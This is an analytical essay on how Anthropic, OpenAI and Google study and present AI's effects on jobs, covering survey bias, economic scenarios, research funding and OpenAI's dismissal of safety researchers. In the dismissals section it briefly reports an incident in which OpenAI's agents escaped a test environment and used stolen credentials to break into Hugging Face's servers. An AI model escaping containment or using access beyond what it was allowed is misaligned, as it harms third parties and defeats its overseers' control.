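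That last result is convenient for a company that sells tools for delegating work. The economists themselves offered an alternative explanation, that enthusiasts may both delegate more and expect better outcomes. They checked whether long-standing users accounted for the pattern and found little change, but said they could not rule this explanation out. The people who delegated most also reported learning as much as anyone else, but the economists warned that these were self-assessments and that skills can erode even while someone reports learning more.

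### Why Claude's usage is not the labour market

People in computing and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30 per cent of the survey's respondents, compared with 4 per cent of US employment. Women made up 12 per cent of respondents. The economists drew a random sample of Claude users, but not everyone answered, and they dropped people with fewer than five sessions. They said the result does not represent the general population.

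The conversations have the same problem and some others. They leave out people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or no AI at all. Legal work can also shrink as a share of Claude's use even while lawyers use Claude more, if programmers' use grows faster. A new coding tool from Anthropic could cause this without any change in the demand for lawyers. Transcripts also don't show whether the user relied on the answer, or whether her employer later decided not to replace a colleague who left.

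The index is more useful for ranking occupations by how much of their work people already do with Claude. The Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used it this way to build a measure called observed exposure. In a March 2026 paper, they reported no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations since the release of ChatGPT, and tentative evidence that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 into those occupations had slowed, according to TechInformed. They soon acknowledged and corrected an error in a hiring chart, where they had swapped the labels for the most exposed and unexposed groups.

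### The 81,000 interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic asked Claude users what they wanted from AI, whether they had got it and what they feared. Over seven days, 80,508 people in 159 countries answered in 70 languages, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 and said it believed this was the largest qualitative study ever conducted, a claim The Next Web found plausible.

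A tool called Anthropic Interviewer, which runs on Claude, made that scale possible. Researchers define a study's goals and questions, and Claude drafts an interview guide. The tool then conducts the interviews and returns the results to the researchers. Anthropic had tested it on 1,250 professionals. In the larger study, the company's own product, Claude, both asked the questions and sorted the answers into categories.

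One question was what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. The most common wish was for professional excellence (19 per cent), then help with managing life and with personal transformation (14 per cent each), according to a summary in daily.dev's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. About 81 per cent said AI had already brought them closer to what they wanted. People also worried about losing their ability to think for themselves, unreliable answers and their jobs.

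The 81 per cent figure needs the most caution, because everyone in the study already used Claude and chose to take part. In a hypothetical trade of 1,000 workers, 400 use Claude. If 80 per cent of those users and 30 per cent of the other 600 workers are pleased with AI, half of the trade is pleased, but a survey of users alone would find 80 per cent. If pleased users were also twice as likely as other users to volunteer, the survey would find 89 per cent. Interviewing more volunteers would make that figure more precise but would not bring it closer to half.

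The people most likely to be missing are those who tried Claude and gave up, those who refuse to use AI, and those who lost work to it and had no reason to sign in again. The AI interviewer's effect on answers is less predictable. Some people may confide more in a machine than in a stranger, while others may hesitate to tell a company's product that they dislike it.

Comparisons between groups of users are somewhat more reliable than overall percentages, because the volunteers in every group are enthusiasts. The economists found that the share of people who felt their job was under threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in their occupation's observed exposure. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. These comparisons could still mislead if threatened workers in some occupations had already stopped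 using Claude.

Anthropic's surveys of the general public can reach people who don't use its products. In its poll of Americans, only 15 per cent said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That result is worse for the company than any headline figure from the 81,000 interviews.

### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, the institute published a model of the US economy that converts assumptions about AI into figures for growth, wages and unemployment. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats the economy as a large collection of tasks and divides workers into two groups. "Cognitive" workers, about 62 per cent of the total, do management, professional, sales and office jobs that AI can affect directly. AI affects everyone else, such as electricians and cleaners, only indirectly.

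The economists multiply the share of tasks that AI can help with or take over by how widely people use AI for them. In the middle scenario, AI can help with or take over 30 per cent of tasks and people use it 40 per cent of the time, so they use AI for 12 per cent of all tasks. The economists then assume how much faster that work gets done, how often AI replaces the worker instead of helping, and how many new tasks appear for people to do. Displaced cognitive workers look for jobs in the other group, and unemployment rises if they leave cognitive work faster than the other group can absorb them.

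| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How widely people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
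| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive jobs compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

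Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions. They are somewhat more cautious than their chief executive, Amodei, who said in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years, according to Fortune (2026). Only the extreme scenario reaches that level. Clark told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that he expects AI to become very good but to enter the economy more slowly than people think.

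Some of the model's simplifications may make its results look too mild. It assumes that displaced workers who switch groups earn the full wage of their new occupation immediately, although studies of real layoffs find lasting losses. It also assumes that spending cuts by unemployed people don't put others out of work, and that robots don't advance quickly enough to threaten the electricians' jobs. The model leaves out catastrophes and financial crises. However, its authors think it probably understates how much AI could speed up innovation.

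The effect on wages depends heavily on how quickly businesses can add capital such as data centres. The economists assumed a fairly fast response because investors around the world pay for computing and companies can build it within a year or two, though they admit that past rates of saving would imply a slower one. With a much slower response, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 per cent below its no-AI level instead of 9.7 per cent above it. The economists published this test in the paper, but a reader who sees only the main results would not know that the effect on wages can turn negative.

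The economists surveyed 10,980 US adults and found that the typical person's expectations matched the substantial scenario, but this headline result also calls for caution. Only 3,259 people answered all the questions the model needed. For settings the survey did not cover, such as how many new tasks AI creates, the economists used the values from the substantial scenario, which accounts for some of the agreement.

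Anthropic also offers a plain-language version where visitors can enter their own assumptions. There, the company tells them that in the fastest-growing scenarios society will be far wealthier, so the challenge is to share the gains. That follows from the model, which has no setting for deciding to build AI more slowly. The company's June policy paper also calls sharing the gains the central challenge. Both focus on what governments should do after AI companies succeed, which is a fair question but also a comfortable one for an AI company. McCrory made the broader point in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined".

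### The two funds

Anthropic also pays other people to study these questions. Associated Press' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that the company made this pledge in June 2026. Euronews' *Anthropic pledges more than €170 million to study AI's impact on jobs* (2026) reported that, alongside the pledge, Anthropic proposed policies for governments to follow if unemployment rose sharply, and that Amodei suggested taxes on AI companies might one day fund a universal basic income.

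The fund pays outside researchers, but Anthropic wrote its agenda. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (July 2026) sets out five priority areas, including AI's effect on workers inside firms and ways to help people through a change of job. The fund supports research on "interventions to prepare society", which nearly any labour economist would consider worthwhile. A researcher who wanted to study whether AI companies exaggerate their products' benefits to employers might have to look for money elsewhere. Labour economics is not a rich field, and $200 million can influence which questions its younger researchers take up, even if the funder never comments on a result.

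On 18 October, Anthropic announced a much larger commitment of 5 per cent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay particular groups of people, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The company gave the labour market as an example of where it might need "bolder approaches". It said the fund, the founders' earlier pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together put roughly 20 per cent of its shares towards the public good.

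At the $83 price of the November share sale, the fund's 847 million shares were worth about $70 billion, some 350 times the size of the research fund. The larger fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, whose board decides how to distribute the shares until it approves a separate governance structure, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compared the announcement with Anthropic's S-1. (Token Runner discloses that it is built with Claude.) The board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price rises by half and stays there, but it does not have to.

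Zinner (2026) explained in *Anthropic After the IPO* that a separate body of trustees elects four of the board's seven directors, and that the co-founders hold a special share with enough votes to elect the other three. The trustees choose their own successors. People who bought shares in November therefore have almost no say over the fund, and neither do the workers it might help. Still, the trustees' majority offers some protection against a board that thinks only of the share price.

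Anthropic said in October that the contribution needed stockholders' approval, but the S-1 eight days later described the shares as already contributed and did not mention a vote. Anthropic also promised not to use the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, which would keep the fund separate from the company's political donations, but the S-1 does not include that promise. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

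The timing helped the company's image. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reported the pledge alongside the coming record share sale and an increasingly negative public reaction to AI. Anthropic compared itself favorably with technology companies that give executives more shares as the share price rises. A $70 billion gift would be a costly signal, which is believable because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. But Anthropic bears that expense only when the shares leave its control, and until then it has both the credit for the pledge and the shares.

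### Findings that could hurt the company

The institute's economists have published several results that a cautious communications department might have held back. Before the institute existed, the September 2025 edition of the index showed that three-quarters of companies working with Claude handed it entire tasks. Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025) took its headline from that finding. The March 2026 paper raised the possibility that young people were already finding it harder to get hired. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported that McCrory told a Harvard audience in September that he expected AI to widen inequality between workers, because the people adopting it tend to earn more.

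Anthropic warns about AI's effect on entry-level jobs, and in October it published research on its own hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was filling a smaller share of its technical posts with junior people. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as its employees.

The same study reported more code per person, more sales per salesperson and more contracts processed. An investor reading it ten days before the S-1 appeared could have taken it as a demonstration of the product. Adverse findings at an AI lab have this problem because evidence that AI replaces people is bad publicity but also advertises what the lab sells.

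Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published four days after the company's shares began trading, similarly combines an uncomfortable finding about hiring with advice on reorganising jobs that could be used in sales presentations. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard about few layoffs but less hiring. They also heard that the most valuable uses of AI often required companies to reorganise jobs around it. Reduced hiring mostly hurts people who never joined these companies, so interviews with staff are unlikely to reach them.

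McCrory's disagreement with his chief executive is harder to classify. In July he wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune described as a rebuttal of Amodei's warnings. His public contradiction of the head of his company shows that he has some freedom, but the finding also reassures customers and weakens the case for special taxes, so the company had little reason to stop him. A study showing that Claude's business customers gained nothing from using it, or that people who relied on it became worse at their jobs, would be stronger evidence of freedom. Such a result would hurt sales without suggesting that the product is powerful, and none of the institute's main studies of work has reported one.

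### What the company did with what it heard

The 81,000 interviews raised questions for the institute's economists about how people's worries related to their use of Claude, so in April 2026 they launched the linked survey to follow up. Anthropic tells interview participants that it may share their data with outside researchers or journalists, within limits the participants choose.

There is much less evidence that listening has changed the company. Anthropic has not publicly identified a product it altered, a launch it delayed or a hiring plan it revised because of what displaced workers told it. The nearest thing is an experiment McCrory described at Harvard. His team wanted to find out whether Anthropic could steer its models towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though he said, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not". He also wanted to show the company where public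 benefit and commercial interest conflict. Hitzig's job links the economists to the people who train the models, so such findings could influence the product.

The public benefit fund could count as a response to workers' fears, but Anthropic said bolder approaches were needed because of the pace of AI progress, and did not cite anything workers had said. Eight months is a short time to change a large company's behaviour, but it was long enough to publish one example of a change, if there was one.

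### Who else could do this research

Anthropic's main argument for keeping such research inside the company, made in its May research agenda, is that studying AI's effects on the economy and society requires close contact with the most advanced systems, just as safety research does (Anthropic, 2026). This is true for some questions. Nobody outside Anthropic can link a person's survey answers to her conversations with Claude, and few outsiders could have counted the hours that the company's AI agents worked.

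Some questions about AI and work can be studied with data from outside Anthropic. Governments hold the records of employment, wages and unemployment, and the US Census Bureau asks firms directly whether they use AI. Korinek and colleagues needed those sources for their own model. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic's economists wrote that Claude's impact would ultimately show up in employment and productivity statistics as much as in its logs. Microsoft and the payments company Ramp have also released some usage data.

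Anthropic does give outsiders some access, regularly publishing data from the index and offering researchers grants and free use of its models. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) is an example of the research this makes possible. The two economists, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations before and after AI tools spread. Real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the occupations with the heaviest use of Claude, relative to the rest, with no detectable change in employment. That suggests employers were keeping the gains from AI by paying less, a less flattering account than one of rising productivity.

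Their result has its own weaknesses. The occupations that use Claude most may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI, such as a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic. The largest effect, a drop of 24.3 per cent, was among service workers, which is puzzling because higher-paid people do most of the adopting in McCrory's data. Anthropic released the figures, so other economists can now debate this.

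Outsiders can't repeat or check Claude's sorting of the transcripts because, for good reasons of privacy, they have no access to them. They also can't use the transcripts to answer questions that Anthropic's economists did not think of. The company could reduce this problem without exposing anyone's conversations by letting independent researchers submit questions, running them through its private system and committing in advance to publish the answers. It has already let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, review internal evidence about the pace of Anthropic's AI research.

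Jason Furman, the Harvard economist who moderated McCrory's talk, said he hoped McCrory would come back and explain which of his forecasts had been wrong and why. Furman admitted that his own forecasts were wrong too. The 2030 scenarios should make this possible, because anyone can compare their assumptions about AI use and hiring with official statistics. But the three scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so until then almost any employment figures will be compatible with all of them.

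## Disputes over what OpenAI's researchers may publish

By 2025, some of OpenAI's economists reportedly doubted that the company would let them publish unwelcome results. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on an investigation that outsiders were also conducting. Much of the evidence in both disputes is still inside the company.

### The economists' complaint

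In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told the magazine that the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to the article's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, left OpenAI in September 2025. It is unclear from WIRED's wording whether the other person left the company or only the team.

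Cunningham told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to people who told WIRED about it. Cunningham declined to comment. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal memo that WIRED obtained. He wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world itself, it should also "build the solutions" and not only point out problems. OpenAI told WIRED that it had only expanded the scope of the team's work.

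Cunningham's departure, Kwon's memo and the company's reply are on the record, but the central claim, that OpenAI held back unfavourable research, rests on the four sources. Nobody has made public a finished paper that the company refused to release. The sources may have learned some of what they said from one another, and a researcher can see the rejection of a weak paper as censorship.

OpenAI's reply is consistent with what the sources said, because a team can study more subjects than before and still publish fewer unwelcome results. The view in Kwon's memo is defensible, since a government can do more with a study of job losses if it comes with a proposal for helping the people affected. But if researchers can publish good news right away and must find a solution before publishing bad news, the bad news will come out later, and some of it never will. That could happen even if nobody at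 OpenAI intends to suppress a result.

A year earlier, two former employees had complained under their own names about constraints on publishing research at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who led a team called AGI Readiness, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that some limits on publishing are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him.

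Both men left before the period WIRED described, and Kokotajlo was talking about safety research, so they can't confirm what happened to the economists in 2025. But their accounts make it less likely that the complaint came from a single disappointed author.

Brundage's departure also changed who OpenAI's economists worked under. They had been part of his AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI broke up when he left, according to Fortune (2024). That team's job was to ask whether OpenAI and the world were ready for the company's technology. The economists then came under a new chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji. He reported to Chris Lehane, a political strategist whose department dealt with governments and who was later put in charge of TBPN.

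### What OpenAI has published about work

OpenAI has published alarming research on jobs in the past. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by its researchers Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and Pamela Mishkin and the economist Daniel Rock, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of US workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent. It did not forecast layoffs.

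OpenAI released three of its best-known publications on work between September and December 2025, around the time Cunningham left and WIRED published its report. None contains a negative finding about jobs.

*How People Use ChatGPT*, which Cunningham co-wrote with Chatterji and others, sorted a large sample of consumer messages by purpose. By mid-2025, more than 70 per cent were unrelated to work. This result is neither flattering nor damaging to OpenAI, and the paper does not measure what happens to users' employment.

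*GDPval* tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared the results blind with other professionals' work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human work in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI published this result even though it favoured a competitor, which is some evidence of honesty. Like some of Anthropic's findings about workers, the result is worrying but also good advertising for AI.

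*The State of Enterprise AI*, from December, was the most favourable of the three. It drew partly on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which three-quarters of respondents said AI had improved the speed or quality of their work. The respondents worked for OpenAI's business customers and were judging their own productivity, and the survey did not include anyone whose job had already been eliminated.

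Three publications from one autumn are too few to establish a pattern. A longer list would still have a more basic weakness, because it would contain only the studies OpenAI decided to release.

### How sound studies can mislead

Selective publication means releasing favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. The published studies then give a false picture overall, even if none of them contains falsified data or a misleading sentence.

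Suppose a company's economists complete 20 sound studies of how AI affects employment in different occupations. Ten find job losses and ten find none. The company releases all ten studies that found no losses and two of those that found losses.

| Invented example | Studies finding job losses | Studies finding none | Share finding losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Released | 2 | 10 | 17% |
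| Kept back | 8 | 0 | 100% |

A reader who collects everything the company has published finds job losses in two of the 12 studies, or 17 per cent, when the true share is half. She may conclude that AI rarely puts people out of work. She may also take the two unfavourable papers as a sign that the economists are free to publish what they like.

Readers could see the distortion only by comparing the 12 papers with the eight that nobody outside the company has seen. The data, statistics and reasoning in each of the 12 are sound. A referee could check them and find nothing wrong, and rival economists could repeat each study and get the same answer.

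Reading all 12 papers together doesn't help much either, unless the reader knows what share of its unfavourable studies the company releases. If it releases all of them, 17 per cent of its studies found losses. If it releases one in five, as in the example, the two published ones represent ten, and the share is half. If it releases one in ten, they represent 20, and the share is two-thirds.

Medicine has a well-documented example of selective publication. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the published record on 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which had received the results of all 74 trials. The regulator judged 51 per cent of the trials positive, but 94 per cent of the trials published in journals appeared positive. This was partly because companies and researchers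 had left other trials unpublished and partly because some articles presented a poor result as a good one. Turner and colleagues could make the comparison only because a regulator held the complete list.

No regulator holds such a list of OpenAI's economic studies. The company could create one by having its economists record each study's question, data and planned method in a public register before they saw the results. Outsiders could then count the entries that never led to a paper and ask why. In the invented example, they would see 20 entries and 12 papers, so they would know that eight studies were missing, though not what those studies had found.

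The company could go further and promise to publish every registered study within, say, a year of completion, whatever the result, with exceptions only for privacy and security. This promise would work badly without a register, because nobody outside could tell whether the company was keeping it. Neither the register nor the promise would stop a company from avoiding a question altogether. An economist who expects trouble over a study of layoffs may propose one on productivity instead, and the register would still look complete.

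Both measures have drawbacks. A register could reveal commercial plans, and a fixed deadline could force researchers to publish work they think is not ready. Delaying register entries and letting researchers mark papers as preliminary would address most of these problems. Anthropic announced no release rule for its institute either, so readers of its research face the same uncertainty.

### Three dismissals

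On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the summer's most serious incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine internal records of the incident, according to NPR. METR used that access to produce a detailed report, released in late August, that reflected badly on OpenAI. It described the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. Korbak was the technical contact for the investigation. Balesni also worked on OpenAI's promise to keep its models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is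 doing and why. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

All three had spoken openly about the dangers of AI in the weeks before they were fired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) collected some of their posts on X. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 per cent. Wang said the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself was hard to overstate. On 11 September, less than a month before he was fired, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

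OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company also denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. An unnamed research leader had told staff the same in an internal memo, which praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI says it circulated the memo the day before the researchers went public, which would mean it was not simply a reaction to bad press.

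The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees, which they also posted on X. They denied mishandling information or leaking concerns about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September. They said the company was writing its internal policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak believed he was following them. They also said Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes these passages from the letter.

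The three researchers also gave differing accounts of the reasons OpenAI had given them in private. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

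Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting work and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove the access. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. If that is accurate, dismissal seems a severe response to an accident. If so, the public description of the case, as the firing of three people who talked to evaluators, also fits the other two better than it fits Wang.

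### What the public record leaves open

OpenAI says the three broke rules about information, while Korbak and Balesni say the company objected to their contacts with outsiders. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because those contacts consisted largely of passing on information. Korbak and Balesni still disagree with OpenAI about whether the material was sensitive, whether managers had approved its release, and whether the company would have treated a less outspoken employee the same way.

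Outsiders could answer the first two questions if they had the messages and the policies in force on the day Korbak or Balesni sent them, but OpenAI has published neither. When TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had violated, the company did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny. Employers often have good reasons not to answer, such as former employees' privacy, an expected lawsuit, or the risk that describing a leaked secret can spread it further. None of those reasons would have prevented OpenAI from giving Korbak a written explanation, which he says he never received. METR, which has at least its own side of the correspondence, declined to comment to NPR.

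It is harder to establish why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. All three had criticised the race to build stronger AI only weeks earlier, and their supporters can point to that timing. But public criticism alone doesn't explain why the company chose them, because more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for a slower pace, and OpenAI presumably did not dismiss most of the signatories it employed. Wang may have been at greater risk than most because she coined the word "pacing", which the letter's organisers used.

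A comparison with other staff would be more informative. If employees who had never criticised the company shared similar material or opened the wrong email and kept their jobs, the official reason would look like a pretext. OpenAI's account would be much stronger if it had dismissed them too. Only the company has the records to make that comparison. The violations may also have been real, but managers might have overlooked them in someone they found less troublesome, which would make both sides' accounts partly true.

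OpenAI had fired researchers over their handling of information before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a document on safety preparations, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. Balesni's account closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. That could mean that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against inconvenient people. It could equally mean that the company has enforced the same strict rule for years, and that safety researchers break it more often because their work gives them more reason to consult outsiders.

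### What staff may tell outsiders

If the researchers are right, an employee whose job is to deal with an outside evaluator can lose that job over how he does it, without seeing the rule he broke. Employees would then be sensible to say as little as possible, answer only the evaluator's questions and send everything through a lawyer. METR would still receive documents, but engineers might not tell it when it was reading the wrong ones.

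If OpenAI is right, its staff have much more freedom to express opinions than to share documents. They may write on X that their employer is endangering the world, as Balesni did on 10 September, but they may not decide for themselves which internal material an outsider should see. That is a reasonable restriction, and it benefits evaluators too, because a company that can't trust its staff to follow agreed procedures will be less willing to open its records to anyone.

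The dismissals could make staff more cautious even if they don't believe their former colleagues. OpenAI dismissed three people over information, and two of them say they thought they had permission. Unless the company explains internally what was allowed, the remaining staff have to guess, and cautious people will assume the rules are strict. Wang wrote that staff were hearing "vague rumors" about the three, which would make it harder to guess correctly. The memo's assurance that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns is of limited help, because someone who wants to show an outsider the evidence for a concern needs to know which evidence is safe to share.

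The terms are clearer for outside testers, because OpenAI has published an account of the confidentiality and publication rules that govern its work with them. The three researchers feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. Altman had said on 12 September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access, and after the letter appeared the company said it was still committed to bringing them in, according to NPR. How much those evaluators find will depend partly on how freely the remaining staff talk to them.

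## Google's forum on the economy, its films and its account of AI research

Google has worked more through partners than OpenAI and Anthropic, which employ the people who speak through their best-known channels. It held a forum on AI and jobs with researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it commissioned films with a Hollywood talent and production firm. In late 2026 it also gave two accounts that suggest different conclusions about how much AI was speeding up its own research.

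### The forum in Washington

On 14 April 2026, Google co-hosted its first AI for the Economy Forum with MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies progress in computing and its effects on the economy. Google's *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* described the guests as "economists, industry leaders, policymakers and experts" but did not name them.

Google wrote that AI's benefits would require a partnership between "companies, workers, governments, researchers and more", but its list of guests in the next sentence did not include workers. On its *AI Works* page, Google includes "labor experts" among the people the forum brings together. The term could refer to union officials or academics, so it is unclear whether any union took part.

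The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, appears as a critic in Axios' *Inside Google's AI jobs push* (2026). Its spokesperson, Steve Smith, said that workers without a union are "at the whim of a CEO" who may use AI in ways that harm them. Earlier, in March, technology companies including Google and OpenAI funded a Washington event in praise of AI, and two days later the AFL-CIO sponsored one on how to fight back, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026).

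Google's premise for the forum was that "neither the benefits nor the risks are automatic or guaranteed". Its chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, told Axios that AI is "something that we get to shape". Few economists would disagree, and Anthropic's Peter McCrory has said much the same about his own scenarios. But the claim also suits Google, because if the outcome depends on everybody's choices, no single company is to blame for layoffs, and Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs describes only what happens if people choose badly.

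Curto Millet said the effect on jobs would depend on what companies and governments do, which leaves little for workers to decide. The choices Google put forward were about adapting to AI, through training, better data and wider adoption. They did not include how quickly to release the technology, which is a choice Google makes.

On its *AI Works* page, Google predicts that AI will "change far more jobs than it replaces", a reassuring forecast that may turn out to be right.

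### Training and legislation

Google announced three training programmes at the forum. One will teach rural healthcare workers to use AI, partly to reduce their paperwork. In another, the non-profit Jobs for the Future will bring together 100 companies to create apprenticeships. The third, with the Manufacturing Institute, aims to train 40,000 current and future factory workers and expand apprenticeships to 15 new regions.

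These programmes may well help the people who join them. But US manufacturers employ more than 12 million people, so the third programme would reach roughly one in 300 of those workers. Training can also create customers. In an earlier programme for American teachers, Google offered its own AI products along with lessons in using AI.

Axios thought Google wanted to define how Washington approaches AI and jobs before policymakers did. The company's lobbying supports that reading, since shortly before the forum it had endorsed a set of bipartisan bills (14, by PPC Land's count). Google said the bills would measure AI's economic impact, equip workers with AI skills and encourage employers to adopt AI in ways that empower their staff. One of the bills on measurement was the Economy of the Future Commission Act, from Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds.

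Better official data would help everyone, including people who dispute Google's claims, but these bills are easy for an AI company to support. None of Google's three stated purposes is to strengthen collective bargaining or to make AI companies pay for the adjustment, as Amodei has suggested they might. The AFL-CIO was exploring its own legislation, with an emphasis on the states.

### What a university partner adds

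MIT's researchers know things about technology and work that Google's staff may not. They also lend the event credibility. An official who would hesitate to attend a Google event about regulating Google's industry can more comfortably accept an invitation that also carries MIT's name.

MIT FutureTech gave the public little account of the forum beyond Google's own. Its *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* (2026) copies the opening of Google's announcement word for word, including "our inaugural AI for the Economy Forum" and the reference to Google's "long-standing commitment" to shaping the transition. The university group may have reused the text only to save time, and doing so is no evidence against its research. But neither host said in its announcement who had paid for the forum or whether Google funds MIT FutureTech.

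Google is more open about its support for other MIT researchers. It backed work by Ben Armstrong and Julia Shah on how to introduce AI in ways that help both employees and employers. They found the most success where AI reduced drudgery, promoted learning and helped people collaborate. Employers could use that finding, and nothing suggests that Google influenced it.

But a study of how to use AI well will not show how many employers preferred to cut staff. As with Anthropic's research fund, a company can slant the research as a whole by choosing the questions, even if it never interferes with the answers.

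Google showed a similar slant after an earlier summit on work, when it published a list of lessons that drew on MIT's research. One was that the greatest barrier to realising AI's potential is "the human element of trust". The company sensibly advised employers to retrain staff and develop new tools with them. But calling distrust a barrier assumes that workers are mistaken, and some may have good reason to expect to lose their jobs to the new software.

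Google's support for David Autor, an MIT labour economist, leaves more room for unwelcome results. According to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program*, he has a three-year fellowship to study how AI affects workers' expertise, wages and ability to learn skills. The company's list of recent research by its staff and collaborators includes two papers on questions whose answers could embarrass it, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* and *Is AI Impacting Entry-Level Jobs*.

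Autor is also well placed to resist pressure because his senior post and reputation don't depend on Google. A younger economist who relies on the company's grants and free computing has more to lose if the funding stops. Google does not say in its description of the programme whether it can review or delay the work it supports.

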